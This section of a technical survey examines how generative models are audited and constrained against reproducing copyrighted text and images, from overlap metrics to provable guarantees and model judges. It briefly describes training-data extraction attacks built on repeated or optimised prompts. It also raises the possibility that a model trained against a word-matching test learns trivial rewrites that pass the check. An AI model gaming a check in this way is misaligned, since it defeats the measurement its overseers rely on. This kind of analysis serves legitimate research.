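*Copyright Detective* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing tool that reports ROUGE-L, the longest shared run, edit distance, an embedding score and Jaccard similarity together. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A high Jaccard score with a low ROUGE-L score suggests that the model has rearranged the original vocabulary. The clockmaker sentences share three of 21 distinct words, which gives a Jaccard score of only 0.14, so a thorough paraphrase avoids detection by this measure too.

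The tool also shows how much scores vary between outputs. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 outputs from each of several models for the same passage of a novel. One model's ROUGE-L scores ranged from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 70B had a median of about 0.42, compared with about 0.1 for the 8B version. An auditor who samples a model once could easily miss serious copying, but a filter that checks every output before the user sees it doesn't have this problem.

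Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as proxies for possible infringement, not legal verdicts. In their sample audit of 30 outputs, ROUGE-L scores averaged 0.43 and reached a maximum of 1, but the book was *The Great Gatsby*, which is in the public domain in the United States.

### AMCR and the same pattern for images

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, define infringement in pictures by a threshold. If I_g is the generated picture and I_r the protected one, their system concludes that I_g infringes when

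D(I_g, I_r) > τ

where D is a similarity score. The formula is a refusal target in its simplest form. It turns a legal conclusion into a cutoff, but the law doesn't supply τ, and the score leaves out whether the similar parts are protected.

AMCR's main improvement is to compare parts of pictures, because a copied logo in one corner may barely affect a score for the whole image. AMCR gives more weight to the regions that the image model associated most strongly with words in the prompt, and uses CLIP embeddings to compare them with each patch of the protected picture. The closest patches have the most influence on the score.

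Yin and colleagues tested this on 4,000 pictures that people had rated for similarity, counting high ratings as infringement. AMCR was 73.5% accurate, compared with 43.1% for SSCD, an existing copy detector, and 28.6% for a pixel comparison. They also measured F1, which combines the share of flagged pictures that counted as infringing with the share of infringing pictures that the system flagged. AMCR scored 0.574, SSCD 0.501 and the pixel comparison 0.443.

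These baselines are very weak. If about 29% of the pictures were infringing, a program that called every picture infringing would get almost exactly the pixel comparison's two scores. A program that called none of them infringing would then be about 71% accurate, nearly as accurate as AMCR, though it would catch no infringement. On a second dataset, AMCR was 59.3% accurate and SSCD 57.3%. The pixel comparison's scores there can't both be right, because an accuracy of 30.7% limits F1 to about 0.47 and the paper reports 0.573. The results support comparing parts of pictures, but they don't show that the threshold is reliable enough to decide what users may see.

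### Lists of blocked names

A name blocklist is the simplest filter to build. The system refuses or rewrites a prompt if it contains an entry such as "Mario". Users can get the same character by describing him, so AMCR extends the list to protected characters' typical features and compares entries by embedding. For each phrase s in the prompt, its risk score is the highest cosine with any entry r on the list R:

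risk(s) = max cos(s, r), for r in R

A language model then replaces the riskiest phrases. In one example, it changed a cheerful plumber with a red cap and blue overalls into a smiling technician with a neutral-coloured cap and a work uniform. This makes Mario less likely to appear, but people are also free to ask for a picture of an ordinary plumber in a red cap. Extending the list reduces missed infringements but interferes with more lawful requests.

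### What overlap catches and misses

Output C, the copied page, is an easy case for word matching, and the filter can show the user exactly which words matched.

Measures of word overlap barely detect output B. Liu and colleagues asked an ordinary version of GPT-4o to write passages from detailed plot summaries of 81 books. Much like output B, the results followed the books' events in new words. Even after 100 attempts at each passage, five-word matches covered only 7.4% of a book on average, and no shared run exceeded 26 words. The 7.4% is lower than the 11.1% overlap between a book and model-written text based on a different book, although the models that produced the 11.1% figure had received extra training. At this match length, a close retelling can have as little overlap with its source as unrelated writing does.

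Overlap tests also catch text that people are free to use. One of CopyBench's examples of a high ROUGE-L score (0.829) is a passage from *Oliver Twist*, which Dickens published in the 1830s. Developers can remove such books from the reference library, but training a model to avoid repetition may also suppress text that is free to use. In the ParaPO experiments, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer paraphrases to text it had memorised. The share of book passages it copied fell from 15.6% to 1.6%, but its success at recalling public-domain books and poems on request also fell, from 26.5% to 1.5%.

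A later version included a switch to allow or forbid copying. With copying allowed, a model that had originally recalled 28% of the quotations still recalled 27.5%. With copying forbidden, it recalled 10.5%, and its copying of web passages fell from 19.9% to 7.6%. The switch preserves lawful quotation only if someone sets it correctly. The correct setting depends on the user's purpose, since a student quoting a protected novel in an essay and a publisher pirating it could need the same sentence.

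### A minimum, or the whole duty?

Overlap tests may still be worth using because they set a clear minimum standard. A developer can announce that the system will block any run of 50 tokens from a listed book, apply the rule to every output, and let outsiders check the results. The rule would need exceptions for public-domain works and some quotations, but it would catch the plainest copying with little effort. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) supports a similarly limited use of benchmarks, treating their scores as signals that a developer should reduce a risk, not as findings of infringement.

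The objection is that developers will treat the minimum as their whole duty. Once a team has a number to improve, it may stop looking for copying that the number doesn't measure. A model trained against a word-matching test might also learn to make the trivial changes that Judge Hand warned about.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) provides some evidence against that last possibility. It tested a model trained to write from source documents without copying their sentences. The model did not start copying just below the threshold, and it produced fewer near-copies than the original model in 17 of 20 settings. But these were near-copies of individual sentences, so the result doesn't show what would happen to plots and characters.

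The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results are more worrying. They show that literal copying can fall while the copying of events increases, though they don't show that OpenAI trained against a word-matching test. Publishing figures for both kinds of copying would make such a shift visible.

A developer could also use the overlap test to block outputs but never to certify them as lawful. The test would block output C and leave open whether A and B are lawful. The system must still either release or withhold A and B. If it releases every output the test doesn't block, the test is in practice the only standard an output has to meet, even if the developer calls it a minimum.

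## Copying as cause: guarantees that avoid defining similarity

Word overlap misses output B, the retelling in new words, because nobody knows how to compute the kind of similarity that matters in law. Another line of research leaves similarity undefined and limits how much any one protected work can influence a model's outputs. It draws on the rule that independent creation is lawful. If a model would have been almost as likely to write a page without ever seeing the novel, the novel probably contributed little to that page. A developer who could guarantee this for every work in the training data would not need to know which similarity test a court will use.

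### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this idea into a definition called near access-freeness. Take a protected work C and imagine a second model, safe, whose training data contained neither C nor anything that copies from it. For a prompt x, the deployed model produces each possible output y with probability p(y|x), and the safe model produces it with probability safe(y|x). The deployed model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work, every prompt and every output,

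log₂ [p(y|x) ÷ safe(y|x)] ≤ k

The number k, measured in bits, limits how much more likely the deployed model can be than the safe model to produce any particular output. It can be at most twice as likely if k is 1, and at most 1,024 times as likely if k is 10.

Now let V be the set of all outputs that are substantially similar to C. The definition gives p(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(y|x) for each output separately, so adding up the outputs in V gives

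p(V|x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(V|x)

The inequality holds whether V contains only exact copies or everything a jury would find similar in total concept and feel, so nobody has to list its members. If the safe model would produce something similar to C once in a trillion attempts, then with k = 10 the deployed model would do so at most about once in a billion.

The bound is useful only if safe(V|x) is small. Vyas and colleagues expect it to be tiny in most cases, because a model trained without C could reproduce it only by chance, with a probability that shrinks exponentially as C gets longer. One exception is a prompt that contains the whole text of C and asks the model to print it. The safe model would print it too, so the bound still holds but is too large to limit copying. They consider this reasonable, since people don't blame a word processor for what its user pastes into it.

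A developer can calculate how likely the safe model is to produce a specific passage, but doing the same for all of V requires knowing which outputs are similar. So although the definition removes similarity from the comparison between the two models, someone still has to assume that the safe model rarely produces anything similar.

### Two models, each trained on half the data

The most literal implementation would train a separate safe model for every protected work. Vyas and colleagues found a way to manage with two. They split the training data into halves, with each protected work in only one of them, and train a model on each half. Whichever half a work is in, the other model has never seen it and can serve as its safe model. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

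p(y|x) = min{q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)} ÷ Z(x)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two models, and Z(x) is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs: a copy of a protected work and two original texts, a and b. The work was in the first model's half of the data.

| | Copy | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
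| Smaller of the two | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Combined model, after rescaling | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The combined model never produces the copy because the second model never does. The smaller probabilities add up to 0.4, so no output can be more than 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as likely under the combined model as under either original. That makes k at most log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 bits.

In general, Z is one minus the total variation distance between the models, which is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities. Here the distance is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.6. The guarantee is therefore

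k ≤ −log₂(1 − TV(q₁, q₂))

The developer doesn't choose k. It depends on how much the two models disagree about a particular prompt.

A second algorithm, CP-k, gives the developer more control. It samples outputs from an ordinary model trained on all the data and discards any that are more than 2ᵏ times as likely under that model as under one of the safe models. If a share ν of the samples passes, the full budget is k + log₂(1/ν), because discarding some outputs makes the others more likely.

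To test CP-k, Vyas and colleagues took a standard collection of tiny photographs and added many copies of two more, which stood in for protected works and made up about 2% of the data. An ordinary model reproduced both. With a threshold of 500 bits, CP-k discarded about 3.5% of the samples, and none of 2,000 outputs copied either picture. By their estimate, a safe model would produce a given picture exactly with a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, which remains tiny even when multiplied by the factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ that the threshold allows. But a picture could differ in nearly every pixel and still be substantially similar, and they don't estimate the probability of producing any such picture.

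They also combined two small language models trained on separate halves of a web dataset. The combined model predicted text slightly better than its components did, so the protection didn't reduce quality by that measure.

### When the budget is too large to rule anything out

Memorisation makes the two models disagree, so k tends to be largest where protection matters most. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) gives an example with ten possible tokens. A model that has memorised a passage gives the passage's next token a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, while a model that has never seen the passage gives each token 0.1. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each token gives a total of 0.19. After rescaling, the memorised token has a probability of 0.53, more than five times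 the clean model's 0.1.

Segal and colleagues built attacks that extract training text from fine-tuned models, and found that earlier defences based on near access-freeness could be highly vulnerable. Their own defence divides each probability by the model's typical probability before taking the smaller value, which in the example reduces the memorised token's probability to 0.15. It also replaces all but a few of the fine-tuned model's probabilities with the original model's. The resulting bounds are orders of magnitude smaller, with no visible loss of quality, but they apply to the adjusted probabilities, so they can't simply replace k in the inequality for V.

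*Anchored Decoding* uses a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, so it doesn't need to split the data. For each token, the method mixes this model's predictions with those of a stronger model, staying as close to the stronger one as a budget allows. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and a prompt that the stronger model seems to have memorised starts with a smaller budget. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the strong model and the safe one, while keeping nearly all of the strong model's fluency and factual accuracy.

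Those are experimental results, and the formal guarantee is much weaker. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) compares the budget with each passage's surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the safe model is to produce it. If the safe model gives a passage a probability of e⁻ˢ, its surprisal is S nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Under a budget of S nats or more, the passage can be certain to appear, so the budget guarantees nothing about that passage.

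*Anchored Decoding* used a setting with a budget of 3 nats per token, or 600 nats for a 200-token answer. The median 50-token stretch of a protected book had a surprisal of about 160 nats, and the budget exceeded the surprisal of all 758 longer passages that Vijayavallabh tested. Cutting the budget to 0.5 nats per token gives 100 nats for the same answer length, but the guarantee still allows a probability of up to 63% for the median stretch. In the main comparison at that lower setting, language models used as judges rated the answers no better than the safe model's own.

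Vijayavallabh proposes a simpler alternative with a much stronger guarantee. The system draws n complete answers from the safe model, and any procedure can pick one of them. An answer can reach the user only if it was drawn, so the probability of outputting it is at most n times its probability under the safe model. With 64 draws, the budget is ln 64 ≈ 4.2 nats however long the answer is, and the probability of reproducing the median stretch is below 10⁻⁶⁷.

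The strong guarantee, however, comes from giving up the stronger model altogether, so the user gets only text that the safe model could write. The largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's checks has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

### Repeated prompts, and a prompt that contains only ideas

Even a small budget may not protect a work if a user can keep asking questions. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves this with a deliberately artificial example in which k is 0.1 and the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip. The deployed model stores its training data as a string of ones and zeros. When a user asks about a position in the string, the deployed model flips a biased coin that gives the correct digit 53.6% of the time.

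That probability is 2⁰·¹ ≈ 1.07 times the safe model's 50%, so every answer stays within the budget. But a user who asks about the same position 5,000 times and takes the majority answer will almost certainly get the right digit. Repeating this for every position recovers the whole training set. Although nobody would build such a model, the definition permits it.

The proof concerns an extreme case, but Cohen also discusses experimental evidence from an attack on image models by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi. They repeated a prompt many times and kept the output closest to a target picture. This raised the success rate from 0.40% to 13.64% with the picture's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with specially optimised prompts. They tested a modified form of CP-k that fixed the share of outputs to keep instead of the threshold, so the results don't establish how the original would perform.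 They also had to know the target picture to choose the closest output, and an innocent user would not know it.

Picking one answer from several draws handles repetition better because the budgets add up. With 64 draws per answer, a user can ask 38 questions before the total budget exceeds the surprisal of the median stretch. A public chatbot would reach that limit almost immediately if users could pool their answers. However, Vijayavallabh argues that the limit matters mainly when the procedure for choosing answers helps the user extract the text.

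Cohen's other objection is that a single prompt describing a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, can make a model return the work word for word. The proof starts with a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas, so when a user types that description, the model looks up the work and prints it. The question is whether combining two such models, each trained on half the data, prevents this.

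A model that combines two others by taking the smaller of their probabilities for each output, then rescaling, can still copy a work from the training data. Suppose the work is in the first model's half of the data, and that model, given a description of the work, produces a copy with probability 1. The second model has never seen the work, but might produce the same words by chance with a probability of one in a million, dividing the rest equally between two other outputs, a and b. The smaller probabilities are one in a million for the copy and zero for a and b, so after rescaling, the combined model produces the copy every time.

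In the earlier example, the copy was ruled out because the second model gave it zero probability. Here it remains because it is the only output to which both models give a nonzero probability. The formula still holds, but k is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, so the bound on copying is 2²⁰ × 10⁻⁶, or roughly 1.

This argument works against the algorithm, but not against the definition when k is small and fixed. If k were 1.32 for every prompt, the combined model could produce the copy at most 2.5 times in a million. The algorithm can't guarantee a fixed k, because k depends on how much the models disagree. The coin-flipping model does have a fixed k, but it still fails when the user asks enough questions.

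### Tainted models and blameless users

Cohen calls a training method tainted if one fixed procedure, given only the unprotected ideas of a work in the training data, can extract a copy of that work from the resulting model more than 99% of the time. The procedure must work whatever the training data are. Because the same procedure has to work for every possible novel, the person following it can't be supplying the novelist's sentences. The lookup table and the coin-flipping model are both tainted, so a definition they satisfy can't be enough to prevent infringement.

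No definition can protect every user, since someone can always paste in a chapter and ask the model to repeat it. Cohen therefore tries to protect only blameless users, those who don't cause the copying themselves. The definition of blame comes from clean-room design, in which engineers make a compatible product from a description of what an existing product does but never see the product itself, so any resemblance is independent.

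For a language model, the clean room is an imaginary setting in which the model is trained again on the same data without a protected work C or anything derived from it. The same user, with the same knowledge and habits, works with this model instead of the real one. The user is β-blameless if, for every C, the chance of producing something substantially similar to C in this setting is at most β. The same limit applies to protected works that the training data never drew on.

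A training method is then (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user, when using the real model, has at most a κ chance of producing something similar to any protected work. Here κ is the risk the user accepts, and β is how careful the user has to be.

This definition covers a whole session, no matter how many prompts the user sends or how they edit the results. Cohen proves that it excludes tainted training methods, assuming that authors can express the same ideas in many sufficiently different ways. The definition also allows for what users already know. A children's author who owns *Green Eggs and Ham* can still be blameless, provided she wouldn't copy it when working with a model trained without it.

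Nobody can check whether a user is blameless, including the user. Cohen admits having no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, beyond the everyday observation that most of us manage not to copy them. This observation is probably true of long passages, but it is less convincing for a melody or a plot, which people can remember without knowing where it came from.

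### Differential privacy and golden data

Differential privacy is a way to train a model so that no single item in the data can affect it much. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one item, and let M be a training method that includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ eᵉ · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where eᵉ means e raised to the power ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ allows for a small extra probability. Developers usually limit how much each training example can change the weights and then add random noise, which tends to make the model worse or more expensive to train.

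The guarantee applies to the model itself, so it covers anything a user does with the model, including asking thousands of questions. Near access-freeness applies only to individual outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model whose weights contained the entire training set would satisfy it, as long as the outputs stayed within the budget.

Protection against the influence of one item isn't enough if a novel appears in the data a hundred times. Cohen therefore requires a golden dataset, in which at most one item derives from any given protected work. A golden dataset could include the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It could include any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is not under copyright.

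With golden data, the theorem follows quickly. Moving from the real training data to the clean room for C removes at most one item. By differential privacy, a β-blameless user's chance of producing something similar to C with the real model is then at most eᵉβ + δ. Adding this up over the N protected works that the data draw on, and adding another β for all other protected works, gives

κ = (eᵉN + 1)β + Nδ

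Cohen applies this to someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk, with ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ apparently zero. The paper gives the required β as about 10⁻⁶, but the theorem requires a much smaller number:

β = 0.1 ÷ (148.4 × 200,000 + 1) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁹

With β = 10⁻⁶, the bound on the risk would be about 30, which is no limit at all because a probability can't exceed 1. The paper's β of 10⁻¹⁵ for a famous novelist who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk is also too large. The theorem gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

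The correction matters because Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The toast is still within the accepted risk at 10⁻⁹, but at 10⁻⁶ the theorem would cover a dataset drawing on only about 670 protected works. Nobody has measured which guess is closer, and such rare events would be hard to measure in people.

The formula probably overstates the risk because it adds up the chances of copying every work in the data, and a toast is very unlikely to resemble most of them. Cohen suggests counting only works that share the ideas the user is writing about. This could make N much smaller, but someone would have to decide which works share those ideas.

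Making golden data is harder still. Cohen considers it hopeless for the huge datasets used to train a general model from scratch, but expensive but feasible for tens of thousands of items, which can be enough to fine-tune an existing model. The guarantee then limits only the influence of the fine-tuning data. If the model had already memorised *Harry Potter*, as Llama 3.1 70B has, private fine-tuning wouldn't remove the memorised text.

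### What the guarantee would prove in court

Vyas and colleagues suggest that a developer could show that an output is close to one a model might have produced without access to the plaintiff's work, but they leave open whether courts would accept this. Lee and colleagues, in a passage that Cohen quotes, say that copyright doesn't work this way, because a defendant who copied from the plaintiff can't defend itself by showing that it would otherwise have copied the same work from elsewhere.

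The objection is right about the law. Independent creation depends on how a work was actually made, and comparing the real model with a hypothetical one doesn't establish where a particular output came from, especially if the real model trained on the plaintiff's work.

Cohen agrees that the proposed defence would fail and calls access a red herring. On this view, near access-freeness can help only by making similar outputs rare. Developers may still want that, since they will rarely be sued over infringing text if their systems rarely produce it.

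Chiba-Okabe (2024), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety*, similarly distinguishes predicting infringement from judging it afterwards. A low probability of similarity is useful before anyone has used the model. Once a court has an output and a novel, the judge or jury can compare them directly, and how rarely the model produces such outputs doesn't change how similar these two are.

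The guarantee could affect a dispute over whether the model was trained on the work. Suppose other evidence puts the chance of access at 50%, and the guarantee says that training on the work can raise the probability of any output by at most 10%. Under Chiba-Okabe's formula, even a very close resemblance can then raise the estimated chance of access to only about 52%. That would help a developer who kept its training data secret, which Chiba-Okabe considers ethically questionable, but would be of little help to one whose records already show that the work was in the dataset.

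### Copyright allows influence that privacy forbids

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) objects to the whole strategy of limiting influence. Privacy aims to prevent disclosure of information about a person, however it is phrased, while copyright encourages later authors to learn from earlier works and protects only parts of them. A limit on influence can therefore be both too strict and too lenient.

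The guarantee is too strict when the influence is lawful, as with public-domain works, ideas and facts. Copying protected expression can also be lawful. The rap group 2 Live Crew copied parts of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody, and the Supreme Court accepted that parody can be fair use. If only one half of the training data contained Orbison's song, the model trained on the other half would assign the parody an extremely low probability, and combining the two models would suppress it.

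Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that letting the safe model for Orbison's song access the song and use it lawfully would not fix this by itself. The deployed model has to stay close to the safe models for all protected works. If the safe model for some other work has had no access to the song, it will give the parody a very low probability, which is enough to suppress the parody in the deployed model. Every safe model would therefore need access to the song, including those meant only to protect other works.

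The same problem can affect facts. If a single magazine article describes the brass bell in the pilots' bar, a model that never saw the article is unlikely to mention the bell, even though copyright leaves anyone free to do so. Vyas and colleagues partly address this, because their budget of a few bits can let through enough information for a short fact. A longer set of facts, or a detailed bookkeeping method, could need more bits than the budget allows.

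The limit is too lenient when protected expression reaches the model through other works. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of Prince, from which Andy Warhol made 16 works. A model trained on Warhol's versions could reproduce what was original in the photograph even if the photograph itself were excluded from the training data. Even if Warhol's versions were lawful, such a copy could still infringe Goldsmith's copyright.

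Cohen accepts both criticisms but calls the claim that copyright reduces to privacy a straw man. The aim is to find conditions sufficient to prevent infringement, without describing all of copyright law. If the conditions are too strict, the model loses some lawful outputs and researchers can improve the method later, but conditions that are too lenient don't prevent infringement. This is why the clean-room definition removes derivative works as well as the original.

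That answers the objection as far as proof is concerned, but it means accepting false refusals to avoid missed infringements. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the product. A company that generates advertising pictures might be willing to lose every parody, but a chatbot that helps students discuss novels would lose much of its value.

### Deciding which works derive from which

All these guarantees depend on someone deciding what to leave out of the safe model's training data. Cohen represents the answer as a copyright dependency graph, with an arrow from each work to every later work that derives from it in a way that matters legally. The theorems take the graph as given, but in practice a developer would have to draw it.

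Some derived works are easy to identify. Software that finds near-duplicates can detect a second edition of a novel or a pirated copy with a few typing errors. A translation is just as clearly a derived work in law, but it shares almost no words with the original.

Some arrows are hard to decide because they depend on where ideas end and expression begins. Suppose the dataset contains the first Harry Potter novel, a newspaper review, a study guide that summarises each chapter, and another author's story about a school for wizards. The other author's story needs no arrow if it takes only the premise, as output A does. The review probably needs none if it mentions only the premise, but it might need one if it quotes at length. The study guide retells the plot in new words, so it raises the same question as output B.

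If the developer draws no arrow to the study guide, the supposedly safe model will have been trained on the novel's plot and may be able to produce output B. The guarantee would still hold mathematically, but safe(V|x) would no longer be small. If the developer draws the arrow, the dataset isn't golden until the developer removes either the novel or the guide. Treating every work about wizards as derived from Harry Potter would avoid missed arrows, but it would remove a large part of the genre from the training data.

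Openly licensed datasets have this problem too. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's plot summaries under their licence, but the editors who wrote them can't license any protected expression that belongs to the novelists. Cohen makes the same point about licensed adaptations. A model trained on them could learn to copy the original in ways the licence didn't cover. A safe model trained on such material could describe a novel's events in some detail even if none of the novel's text was in its training data.

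The guarantee from differential privacy weakens quickly when we miss that some items derive from a work. If two items derive from the same work, removing both means applying the privacy bound twice, so with ε = 5 the factor for that work rises from about 148 to about 22,000. With ten items it is e⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful. Vyas and colleagues can tolerate m items containing the same work by splitting the data into m + 1 parts and training a model on each, because at least one part must be free of the work. But a novel with a thousand summaries, reviews and imitations could require about a thousand models, each trained on a thousandth of the data.

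The developer also has to decide what counts as one work. Vyas and colleagues treat each picture separately, on the grounds that nobody can copyright a style. If Sobel is right that courts sometimes find protected expression in several pictures taken together, this approach protects too little. For example, a safe model trained without one of Hollie Mengert's 32 illustrations will still have been trained on the other 31.

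Cohen proposes a simpler rule for deciding who should pay when a model does copy. Under this rule, the model's provider should pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could examine the data and testify without reconstructing what the user was thinking. For exact copies, they would mostly count how often the work appears. For a novel that appears once in full and forty times in summary, they would first need to know whether a plot summary takes protected expression, which Judge Stein's ruling on *A Game of Thrones* left undecided.

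## Models as judges of similarity

Courts decide whether a study guide takes too much from a novel by comparing the two. A developer could give both texts to a language model, explain the legal test in a prompt and ask for a verdict or a score, usually with reasons. A model used this way is called a model judge. Unlike a count of shared words, it can recognise a plot retold in new sentences and discount the fact that both texts have a wise headmaster, because such characters are common. But someone has to check whether its verdicts are right, and that is much harder than building the judge.

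### CopyJudge

*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to judge the similarity of pictures. It follows the abstraction, filtration and comparison steps of the *Altai* software case, and assumes that whoever made the new picture had access to the old one.

The system uses a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, to describe a protected picture and a generated one in parts, such as composition, theme, colours, textures and unusual details. Another model then removes from the descriptions whatever copyright probably doesn't protect, including generic concepts, common patterns and public-domain material.

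Three copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, then compare what is left. After seeing sample pictures that people have scored, each copy gives a similarity score from 0 to 1, a confidence level and a reason. Each copy then reads the others' answers and may change its own. This debate ends when all the scores are close together, or after five rounds. Another model reads the scores and reasons and gives a final score, and the system calls the picture infringing if that score is above a threshold. The process takes about 89 seconds, compared with 12 for a single question to GPT-4o.

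In one example, both pictures show a muscular character with green skin. The system treated this as a common trope, identified torn trousers on one character and mystical clothing and weapons on the other, and gave the pair a score of 0.37. The label for the pair was "not infringing".

### Who decided what counted as infringement

For the larger of their two tests, Liu and colleagues used 4,000 pairs of pictures that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted a rating of 4 or more as infringement. For the smaller one, they used three image models to generate pictures of ten cartoon characters and ten artworks. They then picked one infringing and one non-infringing picture of each subject from each model, 120 in total. The labels therefore came from raters and the researchers, not from courts.

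The table gives accuracy, followed by F1, which the AMCR tests also used.

| Method | Rated pairs | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | 27.4% / 0.423 | 51.7% / 0.674 | 50.0% / 0.667 |
| SSCD | 43.7% / 0.444 | 58.3% / 0.706 | 90.0% / 0.903 |
| PDF-Embedding | 79.9% / 0.571 | 61.7% / 0.716 | 81.7% / 0.807 |
| CopyJudge | 75.7% / 0.510 | 91.7% / 0.909 | 93.3% / 0.929 |

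On the rated pairs, CopyJudge did slightly worse than PDF-Embedding, a copy detector trained on 36,000 pairs from the same collection. Judging from the weaker methods' scores, always answering "not infringing" would be about 73% accurate, much as in the AMCR test. CopyJudge was only slightly more accurate than that. It caught nearly half of the infringing pairs, but the raters considered about 45% of the pairs it flagged not infringing.

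It did far better on the smaller test. Its scores imply that it missed five of the 30 infringing cartoon pictures and four of the 30 infringing artworks, and flagged none of the non-infringing pictures. But SSCD made only two more mistakes on the artworks, and researchers who pick pictures by hand will probably leave out the doubtful ones.

A more basic problem is that anyone in the United States may copy eight of the ten artworks, which are by Leonardo, Botticelli, Raphael, Vermeer, Delacroix, van Gogh, Munch and Klimt. A judge that followed the instruction to filter out public-domain material would have found almost nothing to compare, and would have scored badly on this test. CopyJudge flagged 26 pictures of artworks, at least 20 of which must have been based on these eight paintings. In one published example, its reasons for finding infringement included the "iconic nature" of the original,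 but copyright doesn't protect a painting because it is famous.

The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, on 200 of the rated pairs. A single question to GPT-4o gave 73.7% accuracy and an F1 of 0.424. Adding only the legal steps raised these to 76.5% and 0.448. Adding only the sample human scores also gave 76.5% accuracy, with a higher F1 of 0.484, and the full system reached 78.5% and 0.517. The legal steps seem to help a little, but this test can't measure their value properly because people who rate how alike two pictures look have no reason to ignore unprotected similarities. Perfect filtration would therefore sometimes count as a mistake.

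Pairs of pictures with high resemblance scores can also differ greatly in how much is copied. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) examined pairs that received the top score from PDF-Embedding, which was trained on these ratings. Among these pairs, a separate measure of how much visual material the second picture reused ranged from 0.04 to 0.93.

### Using the verdict to change the picture

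CopyJudge can also use its verdicts to avoid infringement. If the infringement score is too high, another model uses the reasons for the score to rewrite the user's prompt, keeping as much of it as possible, and the image model generates a new image. A developer who controls the image model can also change the random noise that the model gradually turns into a picture, since different noise produces a different picture. The system learns by trial and error which noise to use, guided by a reward of −log s, which rises as the infringement score s falls.

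With both methods, the average score for cartoon characters fell from 0.81 to 0.35 on Stable Diffusion, though the pictures matched the original prompts somewhat less well. On DALL·E 3, a commercial model that doesn't let users control the noise, rewriting prompts that didn't name the character lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.55.

However, CopyJudge both guided the changes and measured their success. The results show that the system can produce pictures that pass its own test, but an independent judge might still find them infringing. Liu and colleagues also used the feedback in reverse to make prompts more infringing, which is how they obtained the DALL·E 3 pictures.

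### PSALM

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, by Noah Scharrenberg and Chang Sun, describes PSALM, a model judge for stories that is based on EU law. Six of its ten evaluators measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scenes and fictional world. The other four check for parody, pastiche (imitating a style, usually as a tribute), quotation and stock elements, any of which might make the similarity lawful.

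Each evaluator has GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, answer several narrow questions before it gives an overall score. For characters, the questions cover traits, development, relationships, background, behaviour and role in the story. The model's instructions specify how much each answer should count, with distinctive traits counting a lot and a general role such as "mentor" very little. The overall score must be 0 (clearly different), 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 (nearly identical).

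To validate the evaluators, Scharrenberg and Sun prepared five pairs of passages for each one, with one pair for each possible score. They ran every pair five times, which produced 250 verdicts. About 95% agreed with the intended score, and the average error was 0.037. The paper defines agreement as a difference of at most 0.1 in one place and at most 0.2 in another. The 95% seems to use the looser definition, because the paper puts the share within 0.1 only at "more than four-fifths". Since only five scores are possible, a verdict within 0.1 is exactly right, but the looser definition also counts verdicts that are off by 0.2 and therefore in the wrong category.

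The character and pastiche evaluators performed worst and accounted for every error larger than 0.3. GPT-5-nano sometimes rated closely parallel characters as too different, and it was inconsistent on stylised tributes, rating some as strong pastiche and others as weak imitation. Scharrenberg and Sun note that human experts disagree about these questions too. They conclude that PSALM is more reliable at detecting very high or very low similarity than at deciding borderline cases. The largest errors were on pairs that should have scored 0.8, which is roughly where a developer might want to set a threshold.

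PSALM's developers acknowledge that their validation shows the tool measures consistently, but not that its measurements are legally valid. They designed the pairs, chose the correct scores and weights, and allowed themselves to rewrite an evaluator's instructions and retest it if it failed. High agreement therefore means that GPT-5-nano follows PSALM's instructions, but a court might not accept those instructions as a statement of the law. In particular, PSALM lets a high score on one question make up for a low score on another, whereas a legal claim that lacks a necessary element fails however strong the rest is.

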